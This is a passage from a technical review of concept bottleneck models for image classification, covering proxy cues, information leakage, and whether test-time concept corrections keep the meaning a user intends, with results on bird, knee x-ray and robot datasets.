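Saralajew and colleagues then looked for the design choices that let species information into the scores. The receptive field mattered most. This is the area of the picture that can affect a single feature of the network. In a standard network such as ResNet50, it covers most or all of the picture, so a "red wing" score can depend on the head or the background.

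They restricted it by using BagNets, the modified ResNet50 networks from *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019). An ordinary convolutional layer combines each location with its neighbours, often in a 3 × 3 block, so the receptive field grows with every layer. BagNets replace many of these layers with 1 × 1 layers, which process each location separately. In BagNet-33, each feature depends on a patch of at most 33 × 33 pixels.

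The audit's models compute a vector *z*ᵢ for each concept *i* at every location in the picture and compare it with a learned vector *p*ᵢ that stands for the concept. The score is the best match anywhere:

*s*ᵢ(*x*) = max over locations (*u*, *v*) of cos(*z*ᵢ(*u*, *v*), *p*ᵢ)

With a BagNet, each score therefore comes from one patch. The next table shows results for class-level labels. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the species from the scores.

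| Network | Training | Concept accuracy | Species from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Going from the whole picture to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Evidently, most of the species information that a probe could recover from the ResNet50 scores depended on features larger than a patch.

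Results from the smaller BagNets are harder to interpret. A 9-pixel patch can't show the shape of a wing, so the predictor loses legitimate evidence along with the proxy cues. BagNet-9's concept accuracy is below the 80% or so that it would get by always answering "absent". BagNets are also weaker in general. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Brendel and Bethge's networks had the right category among their top five guesses 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the receptive field, and that they did not test every combination of design choices. They treat the sweep as evidence about where species information enters, but don't claim to measure exactly how much each choice contributes.

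The last row of the table is the clearest result because the network stays the same. When the researchers also trained BagNet-33 to predict the species, the scores contained more information about the species and less about the concepts. Concept accuracy fell by almost 20 points, to below what always answering "absent" would achieve. This is the risk of joint training described earlier, and using small patches did not prevent it.

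Making the concepts share one vector at each location reduced both concept accuracy and species accuracy, probably because one vector can't point towards two different concepts at once. With BagNet-33, concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.2%.

A separate experiment concerned the size of the scores. A standard concept score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them:

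*s*ᵢ(*x*) = ‖*w*ᵢ‖ ‖*g*(*x*)‖ cos θᵢ

A longer feature vector raises every positive score, even if it doesn't match any concept better. When the researchers fixed the lengths of both vectors in a standard CBM, its species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while its concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. They infer that the lengths had carried species information, although squeezing the scores into a narrow range may also have made the label predictor harder to train.

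BagNet-33 with separate vectors and concept-only training was the most restricted model that still predicted concepts well. Its species accuracy was 42.8% with class-level labels and 25.2% with image-level ones, and Saralajew and colleagues place both figures within the reference band around 37.5%. The band comes from image-level labels, so only the 25.2% is directly comparable, and it is 12 points below 37.5%. The restricted model doesn't have more species information than the concepts could supply, but it may have missed some of what they do supply.

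### The head as a stand-in

A local score can still come from a part of the image that doesn't show the object. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognised a tench, a large fish, from a small patch showing only fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding the fish up.

Saralajew and colleagues checked for the same problem in BagNet-33. For each concept that was present, visible and correctly predicted, they tested whether the centre of the patch that produced the concept score was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in a picture 224 pixels wide. They compared the same network trained on class-level labels and on image-level labels.

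| Body part | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so a random point would land within 34 pixels of the right part about 7% of the time. With class-level labels, the evidence for tail and leg concepts was that close less often, and most of it came from the head.

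With class-level labels, every image of a species has the same correct colours for the wing, belly and tail. A bird's head is a good guide to its species, so a model can often predict these colours from the head alone. This is less reliable with image-level labels, which change when the wing is hidden or has an unusual colour, even though the head looks the same.

Even with training on image-level labels, models did only slightly better than chance on a stricter test. The test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the evidence for one was closer to its own part than to the other. It was closer in 57% of cases with image-level labels and 52% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%. Tails and legs are small and often near the edge of the bird, which may partly explain their low scores.

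The researchers also blurred the part that each concept describes. In BagNet-33 trained on class-level labels, the score fell by 0.437 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. It fell by 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area, so the scores did respond to local evidence. But blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

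The CEM's concept scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.017 larger than from blurring a random area and 0.003 larger than from blurring an unrelated part. The blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though the concept scores barely moved.

The CEM's 0.034 can't be compared directly with BagNet-33's 0.437, because the scales, the networks and the cropping of the photographs all differ. Probabilities can also hide changes in a network's raw score. If the score falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. The CEM might therefore respond to the named part more than its probabilities show. The probabilities still fail as explanations, because they are what the user sees, and they changed almost as much when the blur covered an unrelated part. The masking tests by Raman and colleagues gave nearly the same result for a CEM.

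### Labels for each image

Saralajew and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as estimates for other datasets. Lookup works less well where experts label each image separately, as in the SkinCon dataset of skin images. Shin and colleagues found that even when their model was given every true concept value, its error stayed around 29% on SkinCon, compared with 0% on CUB, because SkinCon's concepts aren't enough to identify the diagnosis.

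Expert labels can still depend on the class in less obvious ways. In the knee x-ray dataset that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists labelled each image separately. But for eight of the ten concepts, including all those about bone spurs, they assessed only patients who had at some point shown definite arthritis in at least one knee. Everyone else received zeros for these concepts, so a model could match their eight labels by recognising a healthy knee, without looking for bone spurs. Anyone relying on concept accuracy has to know how the labels were produced, including which patients the experts assessed.

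Parts of the same object also tend to appear together, and image-level labels don't separate them. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a concept model on several datasets in which people had marked where each concept appears. They compared a version that learned from these regions with one that learned only from concept and class labels. To measure concept prediction, they used mean average precision, which is high when images with a concept score above images without it. To measure location, they adapted Huang and colleagues' trustworthiness score, counting a hit whenever the box around the strongest evidence for a concept touched the region marked for it.

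| Dataset | Precision: labels only | Precision: with regions | Location: labels only | Location: with regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI (historic buildings) | 79.0 | 81.5 | 49.2% | 91.3% |
| Pascal-Part (animals and objects) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| PACO-LVIS (objects and their parts) | 88.2 | 88.5 | 39.9% | 83.6% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the high location scores are partly a result of training the models on location. The versions trained only on labels are more informative. They predicted concepts almost as well, but their strongest evidence was usually in the wrong place, even though the box only had to touch the region to count as correct. A photograph that shows a cat's head usually shows its legs too, so a model can predict "leg" correctly from the head, whether the labels describe the species or the individual cat.

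## Does correcting a concept at test time still mean what the user intends?

A birdwatcher who changes "red wing" from 0.2 to 1 means to tell the model that the bird's wing is red. Researchers usually test such corrections by plotting label accuracy against the number of corrections, which gives an intervention curve. A rising curve suggests that the label predictor responds well to corrections, but it is weak evidence about the concept predictor.

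### What an intervention curve measures

Suppose a user corrects the concepts in a set *S*. For each concept *i*, the label predictor then receives

*c*ᵢ if *i* is in *S*, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) otherwise

As *S* grows, true values replace more of the concept predictor's scores. Once *S* contains every concept, the model outputs *f*(*c*), which does not depend on *g*, so the end of the curve measures how well the label predictor uses true concept values. Two CBMs with the same label predictor end at the same point, even if one's concept predictor detects wings and the other's detects reeds.

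The earlier part of the curve does depend on *g*, but a worse concept predictor can make the curve look better. Suppose a label predictor is right on 95% of photographs when it receives the true concepts. With good concept scores, it might start at 90% and gain 5 points once every concept is corrected. With bad ones, it might start at 60% and gain 35.

Koh and colleagues state that they study interventions on a value inside the model, not on the concept in reality. For example, swelling doesn't cause arthritis but often accompanies it. A model can use a "swelling" score to grade arthritis, and replacing that score with the true value can make the grade more accurate. An intervention changes the concept score and measures the effect on the predicted label, so it tests the part of the model that predicts labels from concepts. The masking and swapping tests on birds tested the earlier part,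 by changing the image and measuring the concept score.

Correcting concepts at test time can reveal faults in the label predictor, the part of the model that maps concepts to the final output. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model jointly with too little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing its concept predictions with true values slightly increased its error. In their main x-ray models, true values for just two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of those values came from a single radiologist's reading, so the test was fairly realistic. Interventions helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer than when it was a small neural network, although concept accuracy was similar.

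Such gains are limited evidence of faithfulness. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that captions a picture and then classifies the caption. To test faithfulness, the researchers added one typical concept of the true class to each caption, which raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes with the most errors. They took the concept from the true class, not from the picture, so the gain shows that the classifier responds to the right words. A captioning stage that missed most of what was in the picture could produce the same gain.

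### An honest correction that does harm

Proxy cues can also spoil the correction itself. Take the two-concept model from the beginning, which computes 4 × "red wing" + 2 × "black belly" for the red-winged blackbird and 4 × "black belly" for Brewer's blackbird. Suppose its "red wing" score actually tracks the species, which the concept predictor recognises from the head. Now give the model 100 photographs of red-winged blackbirds. In 82 of them the red patch is visible, and in the other 18 the bird shows no red, perhaps because it is young or has covered the patch with other feathers. (The numbers are invented.)

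The model outputs 0.9 for both concepts on all 100 photographs. The total is 5.4 for the red-winged blackbird and 3.6 for Brewer's blackbird, so the model names the right species every time. A careful user then sets "red wing" to 0 for the 18 birds without red. Their total for the red-winged blackbird falls to 1.8 while the total for Brewer's blackbird stays at 3.6, so the model names the wrong species.

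| | "Red wing" matches the picture | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the corrections | 82 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| After the corrections | 100 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The user's entries were all true, but in the model, a high score for "red wing" indicates a species that typically has a red wing, which is not what the user means by it. Entering 0 amounts to saying that the bird belongs to some other species.

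The standard test on CUB would not reveal this, because its corrections come from class-level labels, which list "red wing" as present for all 100 birds. The simulated user would raise the score from 0.9 to 1, and the model would still be right every time.

Shin and colleagues describe a real case involving black terns with white underparts. Their model identified the species correctly when it wrongly predicted black underparts, but could get the species wrong when it predicted the actual colour. A user could help the model with such a bird only by entering "black", which is false. They point out that the same problem could arise with photographs of people. If most physicians in the training data were white and race were one of the concepts, the model might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only if it predicted the wrong race.

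Hidden body parts cause a similar problem. Shin and colleagues took CUB photographs on which a model had predicted every concept correctly, then followed a common practice of entering 0 for any concept the annotators could not see. The error rate rose to more than seven times its original level. Koh and colleagues had avoided this by correcting only visible concepts, but a user asked a yes-or-no question about a hidden wing may well answer "no".

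### What the label predictor learned from

In independent training, the label predictor learns from true concept labels rather than from scores that track the species. Whether this solves the problem depends on what "true" means in the dataset.

Suppose there is a third concept, "dark eye", which red-winged blackbirds have and male Brewer's blackbirds lack. With class-level labels, every training example has either both a red wing and a dark eye or neither. The 18 unusual birds have a dark eye and no red, a combination that never occurs in training. Any set of weights that separates the two species' lists fits the data perfectly, so the training data don't determine the answer for these birds. If the two concepts get equal weight, the dark eye and the missing red cancel out.

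With image-level labels, the label predictor sees red-winged blackbirds both with and without visible red. Suppose that the two species are equally common, that no Brewer's blackbird shows red, and that annotators record a dark eye for 95% of red-winged blackbirds and 5% of Brewer's, whatever the wing looks like. For a bird with a dark eye and no red, the probability that it is a red-winged blackbird is

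(0.18 × 0.95) / (0.18 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05) = 0.77

A label predictor that has learned these frequencies correctly labels about 17 of the 18 birds after the user's correction. It relies heavily on red when red is present, but also accounts for birds without red.

Without the eye, the same calculation gives 18/118, or 15%, and the label predictor would predict Brewer's blackbird. In that case the correction still means what the user intends, but the remaining concepts are not enough to identify the bird.

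This second case is common in practice. In the audit of CUB, true image-level labels identified the species only 37.5% of the time. Independent training on such labels preserves the meaning of a correction but greatly reduces accuracy. Joint training avoids that loss of accuracy but no longer preserves the meaning, because a label predictor that learns from scores that track species will rely on them, whatever kind of labels the concept predictor was given.

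### The case for some leakage

Most real concept sets are incomplete, and a model that passes on only the listed concepts cannot be accurate with an incomplete set. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* therefore argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, and defines a benign form of leakage.

The definition splits the representation of each concept into two parts. An intervention overwrites the first part, *C̄*ᵢ, and leaves the second, the residual *R*ᵢ, as it was. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, where *I* is mutual information, *Y* the label, *X* the photograph and *C* the true concepts:

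- Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)
- Localisation: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ)

Under sufficiency, the residuals hold all the information about the label that the photograph provides beyond the concepts. Under localisation, the part a user overwrites carries as much information about the label as the true concept does, given the rest. The subscript −*i* means "all concepts except *i*". If the residual also contained a copy of the concept's information, overwriting *C̄*ᵢ would change little.

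To encourage these properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, which is the label error after replacing every concept with its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*)

A short proof connects this term to sufficiency. It assumes that after an intervention the label predictor receives exactly *C* and *R*. The lowest possible average loss is then the remaining uncertainty about the label, *H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*), which equals *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*). Training cannot change *H*(*Y* | *C*), so minimising the loss maximises the information about the label that the residual adds to the concepts. The proof also assumes localisation, which Espinosa Zarlenga supports with an informal argument that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the slot where the true value appears is simpler than encoding the same information again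 elsewhere.

The main experiment uses a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unlabelled neurons to the bottleneck, classified 73.3% of images correctly when trained with L_int, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM without them. Their concept AUCs were almost the same, at 0.937 and 0.939. Corrections raised the hybrid model's accuracy. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have used information outside the concept labels. Without L_int, the hybrid model and some other leaky designs gained no accuracy from corrections on this task.

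Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the label predictors' weights. For each species, the five bottleneck entries with the largest weights in the hybrid model included on average 4.31 of the independent CBM's top five. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM. So L_int made the label predictor use the named concepts much as a model without the side channel does. But little can be inferred from the five largest weights about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, which may determine many of the predictions.

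These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless. They don't show that a correction means what a user intends, because the task uses class-level labels. The simulated user always enters what is typical of the species, even when the bird is unusual. The independent CBM, the standard of interpretability in these comparisons, learned from the same labels. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets shortcut learning aside as a general problem of neural networks, so the defence of leakage doesn't cover concept scores that depend on proxy cues.

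Another experiment shows that an intervention curve reveals little about how well a model detects concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and trained it with L_int, overwriting those neurons with true concept values but never penalising wrong concept predictions. The network's accuracy still rose as the simulated user corrected more concepts. The neurons also came to track their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81, well below the roughly 0.94 of models with concept supervision.

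### Harm on the way to a full correction

L_int measures the error after a user has corrected everything. Real users correct a few concepts and stop. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens in between, with Espinosa Zarlenga as one of the co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set *S* as the change in the average label loss:

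η(*S*) = loss after correcting *S* − loss before any correction

They first prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The proof constructs a small example. A known concept *C* and an omitted factor *U* are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the quantity to predict is *Y* = *C* + *bU*, where *b* is a large number. The concept predictor outputs *Ĉ*, which is wrong with a small probability *p*. The residual doesn't store *U* itself. It stores *Z* = *Ĉ* ⊕ *U*, where ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 only if its two inputs differ. To recover *U*, the label predictor combines the residual with the concept score:

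*f*(*c*, *z*) = *c* + *b*(*c* ⊕ *z*)

Let *b* = 10, and take a case where *C* = 1 and *U* = 0 but the concept predictor wrongly outputs 0. The residual is then 0 ⊕ 0 = 0, and the true answer is 1.

| | Concept value | Recovered *U* | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The model needs the wrong concept value to interpret the residual correctly, so correcting that value makes the residual misleading. On average, the squared error rises from *p* to *b*²*p*. With *p* = 0.01, concept accuracy is 99%, yet every correction that changes a value makes the prediction worse, and the average squared error grows a hundredfold. The residual still falls short of full sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1.

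The theorem weakens the case for benign leakage less than it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the representations alone can guarantee useful interventions, since their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. Training with L_int also creates an incentive to avoid this arrangement, because storing *U* directly would remove the error after a correction. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks do avoid such arrangements.

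Verghese and colleagues ran their experiment on CUB with image-level labels, so the simulated user reported what a worker had seen in each photograph. They built 80 different sets of 50 concepts, trained hybrid CBMs on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts no longer did harm on average, as the change in loss went from +0.0198 to −0.0019. But 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one harmful state.

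They then added a second term, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after also correcting *i* − loss after correcting *S*)

This lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst harm along the way from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The concept scores became somewhat less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.146, compared with 0.141 for models trained without either term.

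The harm was smaller than the percentages suggest, because Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate step. Even a rise of 0.0054 means only that the probability given to the right species was multiplied by about 0.995 on average (a geometric mean). However, an average over the test set can hide serious harm to the predictions for a few photographs, which matters because a user corrects one photograph at a time.

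The benefits were also small. After training with L_int, correcting all 50 concepts improved the loss by just 0.0019. Having no harmful states is of little use unless corrections also help, because a label predictor that ignored its concept scores would have no harmful states and an L_mono of zero.

In simulations with known causes, Verghese and colleagues found that corrections did more harm when the label depended more on concepts missing from the list. This fits their explanation that a correction can create a combination of concept values and residuals that never occurred in training. A user creates such a combination by changing "red wing" but leaving the other scores that came from the same mistaken guess about the species.

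Other researchers prefer to reduce leakage. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the information that concepts carry about the picture while preserving what they carry about the label, and report more reliable interventions as a result. On CUB, one version of the method raised the species accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM from 70.8% to 72.7%. This is compatible with the case for benign leakage, because CUB's usual class-level concepts already identify the species, so the model doesn't need leaked information. With an incomplete set, a model that passed on only the listed concepts would still lack information it needs to predict the label.

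### Photographs unlike the training data

Leaked information also lets changes in the photographs, such as added noise, affect the label predictor's input even after the user has corrected every concept. In an ordinary CBM, correcting every concept gives the label predictor the same values however noisy the picture is. In a CEM, setting "red wing" to 1 selects the vector for "present", but the network has computed that vector from the picture, so noise in the picture affects the vector.

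Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding random black and white specks to test photographs. Once all the concepts were correct, ordinary CBMs were as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, while CEMs remained much less accurate on the noisy ones. The researchers propose, as a minimum standard, that a model should do at least as well after a correction as an ideal classifier that is given only the corrected concepts. A model that does worse than this would be more accurate if it used only the concepts and not the photograph.

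Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector and adds a part that depends on the picture:

*v*⁺ = fixed vector + (1 − *H*(*p*)) · *r*(*x*)

Here *r*(*x*) is the picture-dependent part, and *H*(*p*) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits, which is 1 when *p* = 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. The vector for "absent" has the same form. An uncertain prediction shrinks the picture's influence. This assumes that unfamiliar pictures make predictions uncertain. Training also drops the picture-dependent part at random, so that the label predictor can work without it. MixCEM met the standard on noisy pictures in most of the tests but fell short on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs whose concept labels came from an automatic system.

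Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the shuffled-background test of Koh and colleagues with an incomplete set of concepts. With every concept corrected, MixCEM was over 10 points more accurate than IntCEM, a CEM variant designed to respond well to interventions. The corrections evidently had not removed the influence of the background, a proxy cue, from IntCEM. In a model that passes on vectors, reeds in the background may still affect the prediction after a user corrects "red wing".

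MixCEM's safeguard can also fail, because a proxy cue can make a prediction both wrong and confident. If reeds wrongly push the predicted probability of "red wing" to 0.99, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, and the image keeps 92% of its influence.

### Users who make mistakes

Most of these experiments assume that the user is always right. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, dropped that assumption in a test with pictures of two fictional kinds of robot, which differ in features such as head shape and whether they have knees. The researchers wrote the rule that decides each robot's kind, so they knew which concepts mattered. They compared true corrections with corrections from a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and from a language model, which was right about 80% of the time overall. The table shows the accuracy of a standard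 CBM with the full set of relevant concepts. An end-to-end network reached 88%.

| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The expert's corrections raised accuracy most when the expert corrected only one concept. Correcting more concepts lowered accuracy again, presumably because the expert was then replacing scores that were more reliable than the expert's own judgement. The language model was no less accurate overall than the expert, but its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the same concept that the CBM could not detect. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers on knees alone, the language model's corrections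 became the more helpful ones. A correction helps if the user judges that concept, in that kind of picture, more accurately than the model being corrected, and average accuracy is not enough to establish this.

On CUB, the CBMs match the class-level labels more often than the workers do. Letting the workers correct the models would therefore lower concept accuracy as it is usually measured, even where the workers were right about the bird.

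Users also need to know which concepts to correct. Shin and colleagues found that halving a CBM's error on CUB took 43 corrections when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain scores. Starting with uncertain scores saves work on ordinary mistakes, but it would steer users away from the confident mistakes that a strong proxy cue produces. In the blackbird example, the model gave "red wing" a score of 0.9 for all 18 unusual birds.

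Skirzyński and colleagues also found that true corrections made nearly all of their models worse when an automatic system had chosen or labelled the concepts. One CBM with machine-labelled concepts fell from 71.9% to 53.6% accuracy when they entered the true value of every concept. As a control, they entered the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, so that no concept changed from "present" to "absent" or the reverse. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the damage must have come from overwriting the extra information in the unrounded scores, regardless of what the user intended. On the concept sets with reliable labels, true values helped more than the models' own rounded predictions did, so the content of the correction mattered there.

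A correction can also have too little effect. Skirzyński and colleagues barred one label predictor from counting knees as evidence against a particular kind of robot, which in practice made it ignore knees. This improved accuracy before any correction, because the concept predictor detected knees no better than chance. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction, because the label predictor ignored the user's correction to the knee concept too.

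### Corrections that keep their meaning

A correction is safest when the picture is typical and the score is wrong. When the red-winged blackbird's wing was in shadow, the birdwatcher's honest answer matched the species' usual description. The correct value was 1 whether the label predictor used "red wing" as a fact about the wing or as a sign of the species. Most of the published gains on CUB come from corrections of this kind.

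Correcting a concept to an unusual value places more demands on the model. The correction keeps its meaning if the label predictor learned from concept values recorded for each image, including such exceptions. It leads to the right label only if the other concepts can still identify that label. If the model passes soft scores or vectors to the label predictor, the extra information they carry must also remain valid after the correction. This is more likely if training included partial corrections and the new image resembles the training data.

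A developer can test this with pictures in which a typical concept is missing, such as red-winged blackbirds that show no red. The developer would enter what a person sees, one concept at a time, and count how many correct class predictions become wrong and how many wrong ones become correct. Entering the model's own rounded concept scores first would show how much of any change comes just from replacing scores with rounded values. Intervention curves on class-level labels can't replace this test, because their simulated user never describes an unusual bird.

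Even a correction that works perfectly fixes only one picture. It overwrites the concept predictor's output but leaves the predictor unchanged, so if the predictor detected a false "red wing" because of reeds, it will make the same mistake on the next bird in a marsh.

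## What does a concept explanation tell us when the concept was read from a proxy?

A user who never corrects a concept still reads the list of concepts as the model's reasons. A doctor who sees the grade "severe arthritis" next to the concept "bone spurs" will probably conclude that the model chose the grade because of bone spurs. That explanation combines two claims:

- The computation claim: the model computed the grade from the value shown for "bone spurs", using it only as a report about bone spurs.
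- The reporting claim: that value reports the bone spurs in this knee.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. In a CEM, the probability shown for "bone spurs" might respond only to bone spurs, while the label predictor uses other information in the concept's vector. In a hard CBM with a linear label predictor, anyone can check how the grade follows from the concept values, but the model might compute the "bone spurs" value from some other feature of the knee.

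### Measuring leakage

Leakage makes the computation claim false. Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of it, using *Ĉ*ᵢ for the model's representation of concept *i*, *C*ᵢ for the true concept and *Y* for the label:

- Leakage about the label: *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)
- Leakage between concepts: *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ)

Real bone spurs help predict the severity of arthritis and other concepts, such as a narrowed joint space. A good "bone spurs" score should therefore help predict them too. Leakage is only the information the score gives about them beyond what real bone spurs give.

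The concept-to-label score from Alshami and colleagues' benchmark measures the first kind. In an invented example, half of all knees are severe, and knowing whether a knee has bone spurs lets us guess its severity correctly 80% of the time. Errors are equally common in both directions. The true concept then removes 0.28 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about severity. If the model's score for bone spurs lets us guess correctly 90% of the time, it removes 0.53 bits. The concept-to-label score is the difference, 0.25.

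Since this score compares two amounts, it can miss an exchange. If the model's score lost some information about bone spurs and gained as much about some other sign of severity, the result would be zero. Ragkousis and Parbhoo avoid this by measuring what the soft scores add once the hard concepts *C* are known:

*I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *Ĉ*, *C*)

As Espinosa Zarlenga notes, researchers can only estimate these quantities in practice, because concept representations are usually continuous and often have many dimensions.

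### How correct concepts carry extra information

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how leakage can arise even when every concept is predicted correctly. Suppose a model must distinguish cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts are useless for the task. But the concept predictor can output 0.97 for "fur" and 0.95 for "tail" when it detects a cat, and swap the two values when it detects a dog. (The numbers are added here to illustrate the pattern the paper describes.) A linear label predictor that computes 100 × ("fur" − "tail") then gets +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, which gives the right animal a probability of 88%.

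Joint training favors this arrangement because, compared with outputting 0.96 for both concepts, it lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.13 while raising the total concept loss by about 0.0001. An explanation such as "cat, because it has fur and a tail" would list two correct concepts that the model did not use as concepts in its decision.

Leakage can occur without joint training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a collection of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor for "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept was ever present, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be perfectly accurate. They then held the concept predictor fixed and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only its two output probabilities. The label predictor was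 right 69% of the time, although the true concepts would allow only 50%.

The concept predictor had never received odd-or-even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Two digits can both be clearly not a 4, but one can be further from the boundary. These differences preserve some of the pictures' original arrangement, which the label predictor can use.

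Another experiment used three independent random numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The concepts were "the first is positive" and "the second is positive", with no concept for the third. When the first two numbers have the same sign, they determine the answer; otherwise it depends on the third. The true concepts therefore allow an accuracy of at most 75% and an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained CBM with only these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75, so the scores had leakage between concepts as well as about the label.

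A spare neuron added for the missing concept didn't reliably come to represent it. The label predictor's weights also made the first concept look more important than it was in the true rule, so someone reading them as an explanation would misunderstand the task even if the concept predictor were accurate.

Even the usefulness of a concept set can depend on technical choices. In a third experiment, true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, while a sequential model's predicted concepts reached 95.9%. Converting the raw scores to values between 0 and 1 reduced this to 89.5%, although the concepts and the task were the same. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against concluding that tremors are a good predictor of Parkinson's disease just because a model's "increased tremors" score is. The same caution applies to the knee models that beat an oracle with a single concept.

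### Hard concepts as a remedy

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents the trick with fur and tail. Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard CBMs on CUB. Their measure of concept accuracy is stricter than usual, because a photograph counts as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
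| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The figure of 0.1% is less bad than it looks, because even if each of 112 concepts were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be right on only 3% of photographs. A label predictor can also name the right species when a few of the 112 concepts are wrong, so doing so doesn't prove leakage. A better reason to suspect leakage is that sequentially and jointly trained soft models still named wrong species after the researchers replaced every concept with its true value, so their label predictors must have depended on something that the true values lacked.

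The autoregressive model in the last row predicts concepts one after another, using both the picture and the concepts it has already predicted. It can learn that an animal with fur doesn't have scales, which makes the concept list more consistent and the hard model more accurate. But if most birds with a black crown also have a black throat, the model can report a black throat partly because it has reported a black crown. A change that protects the computation claim can therefore weaken the reporting claim, and concept accuracy on CUB's class-level labels would rise whether or not this happened.

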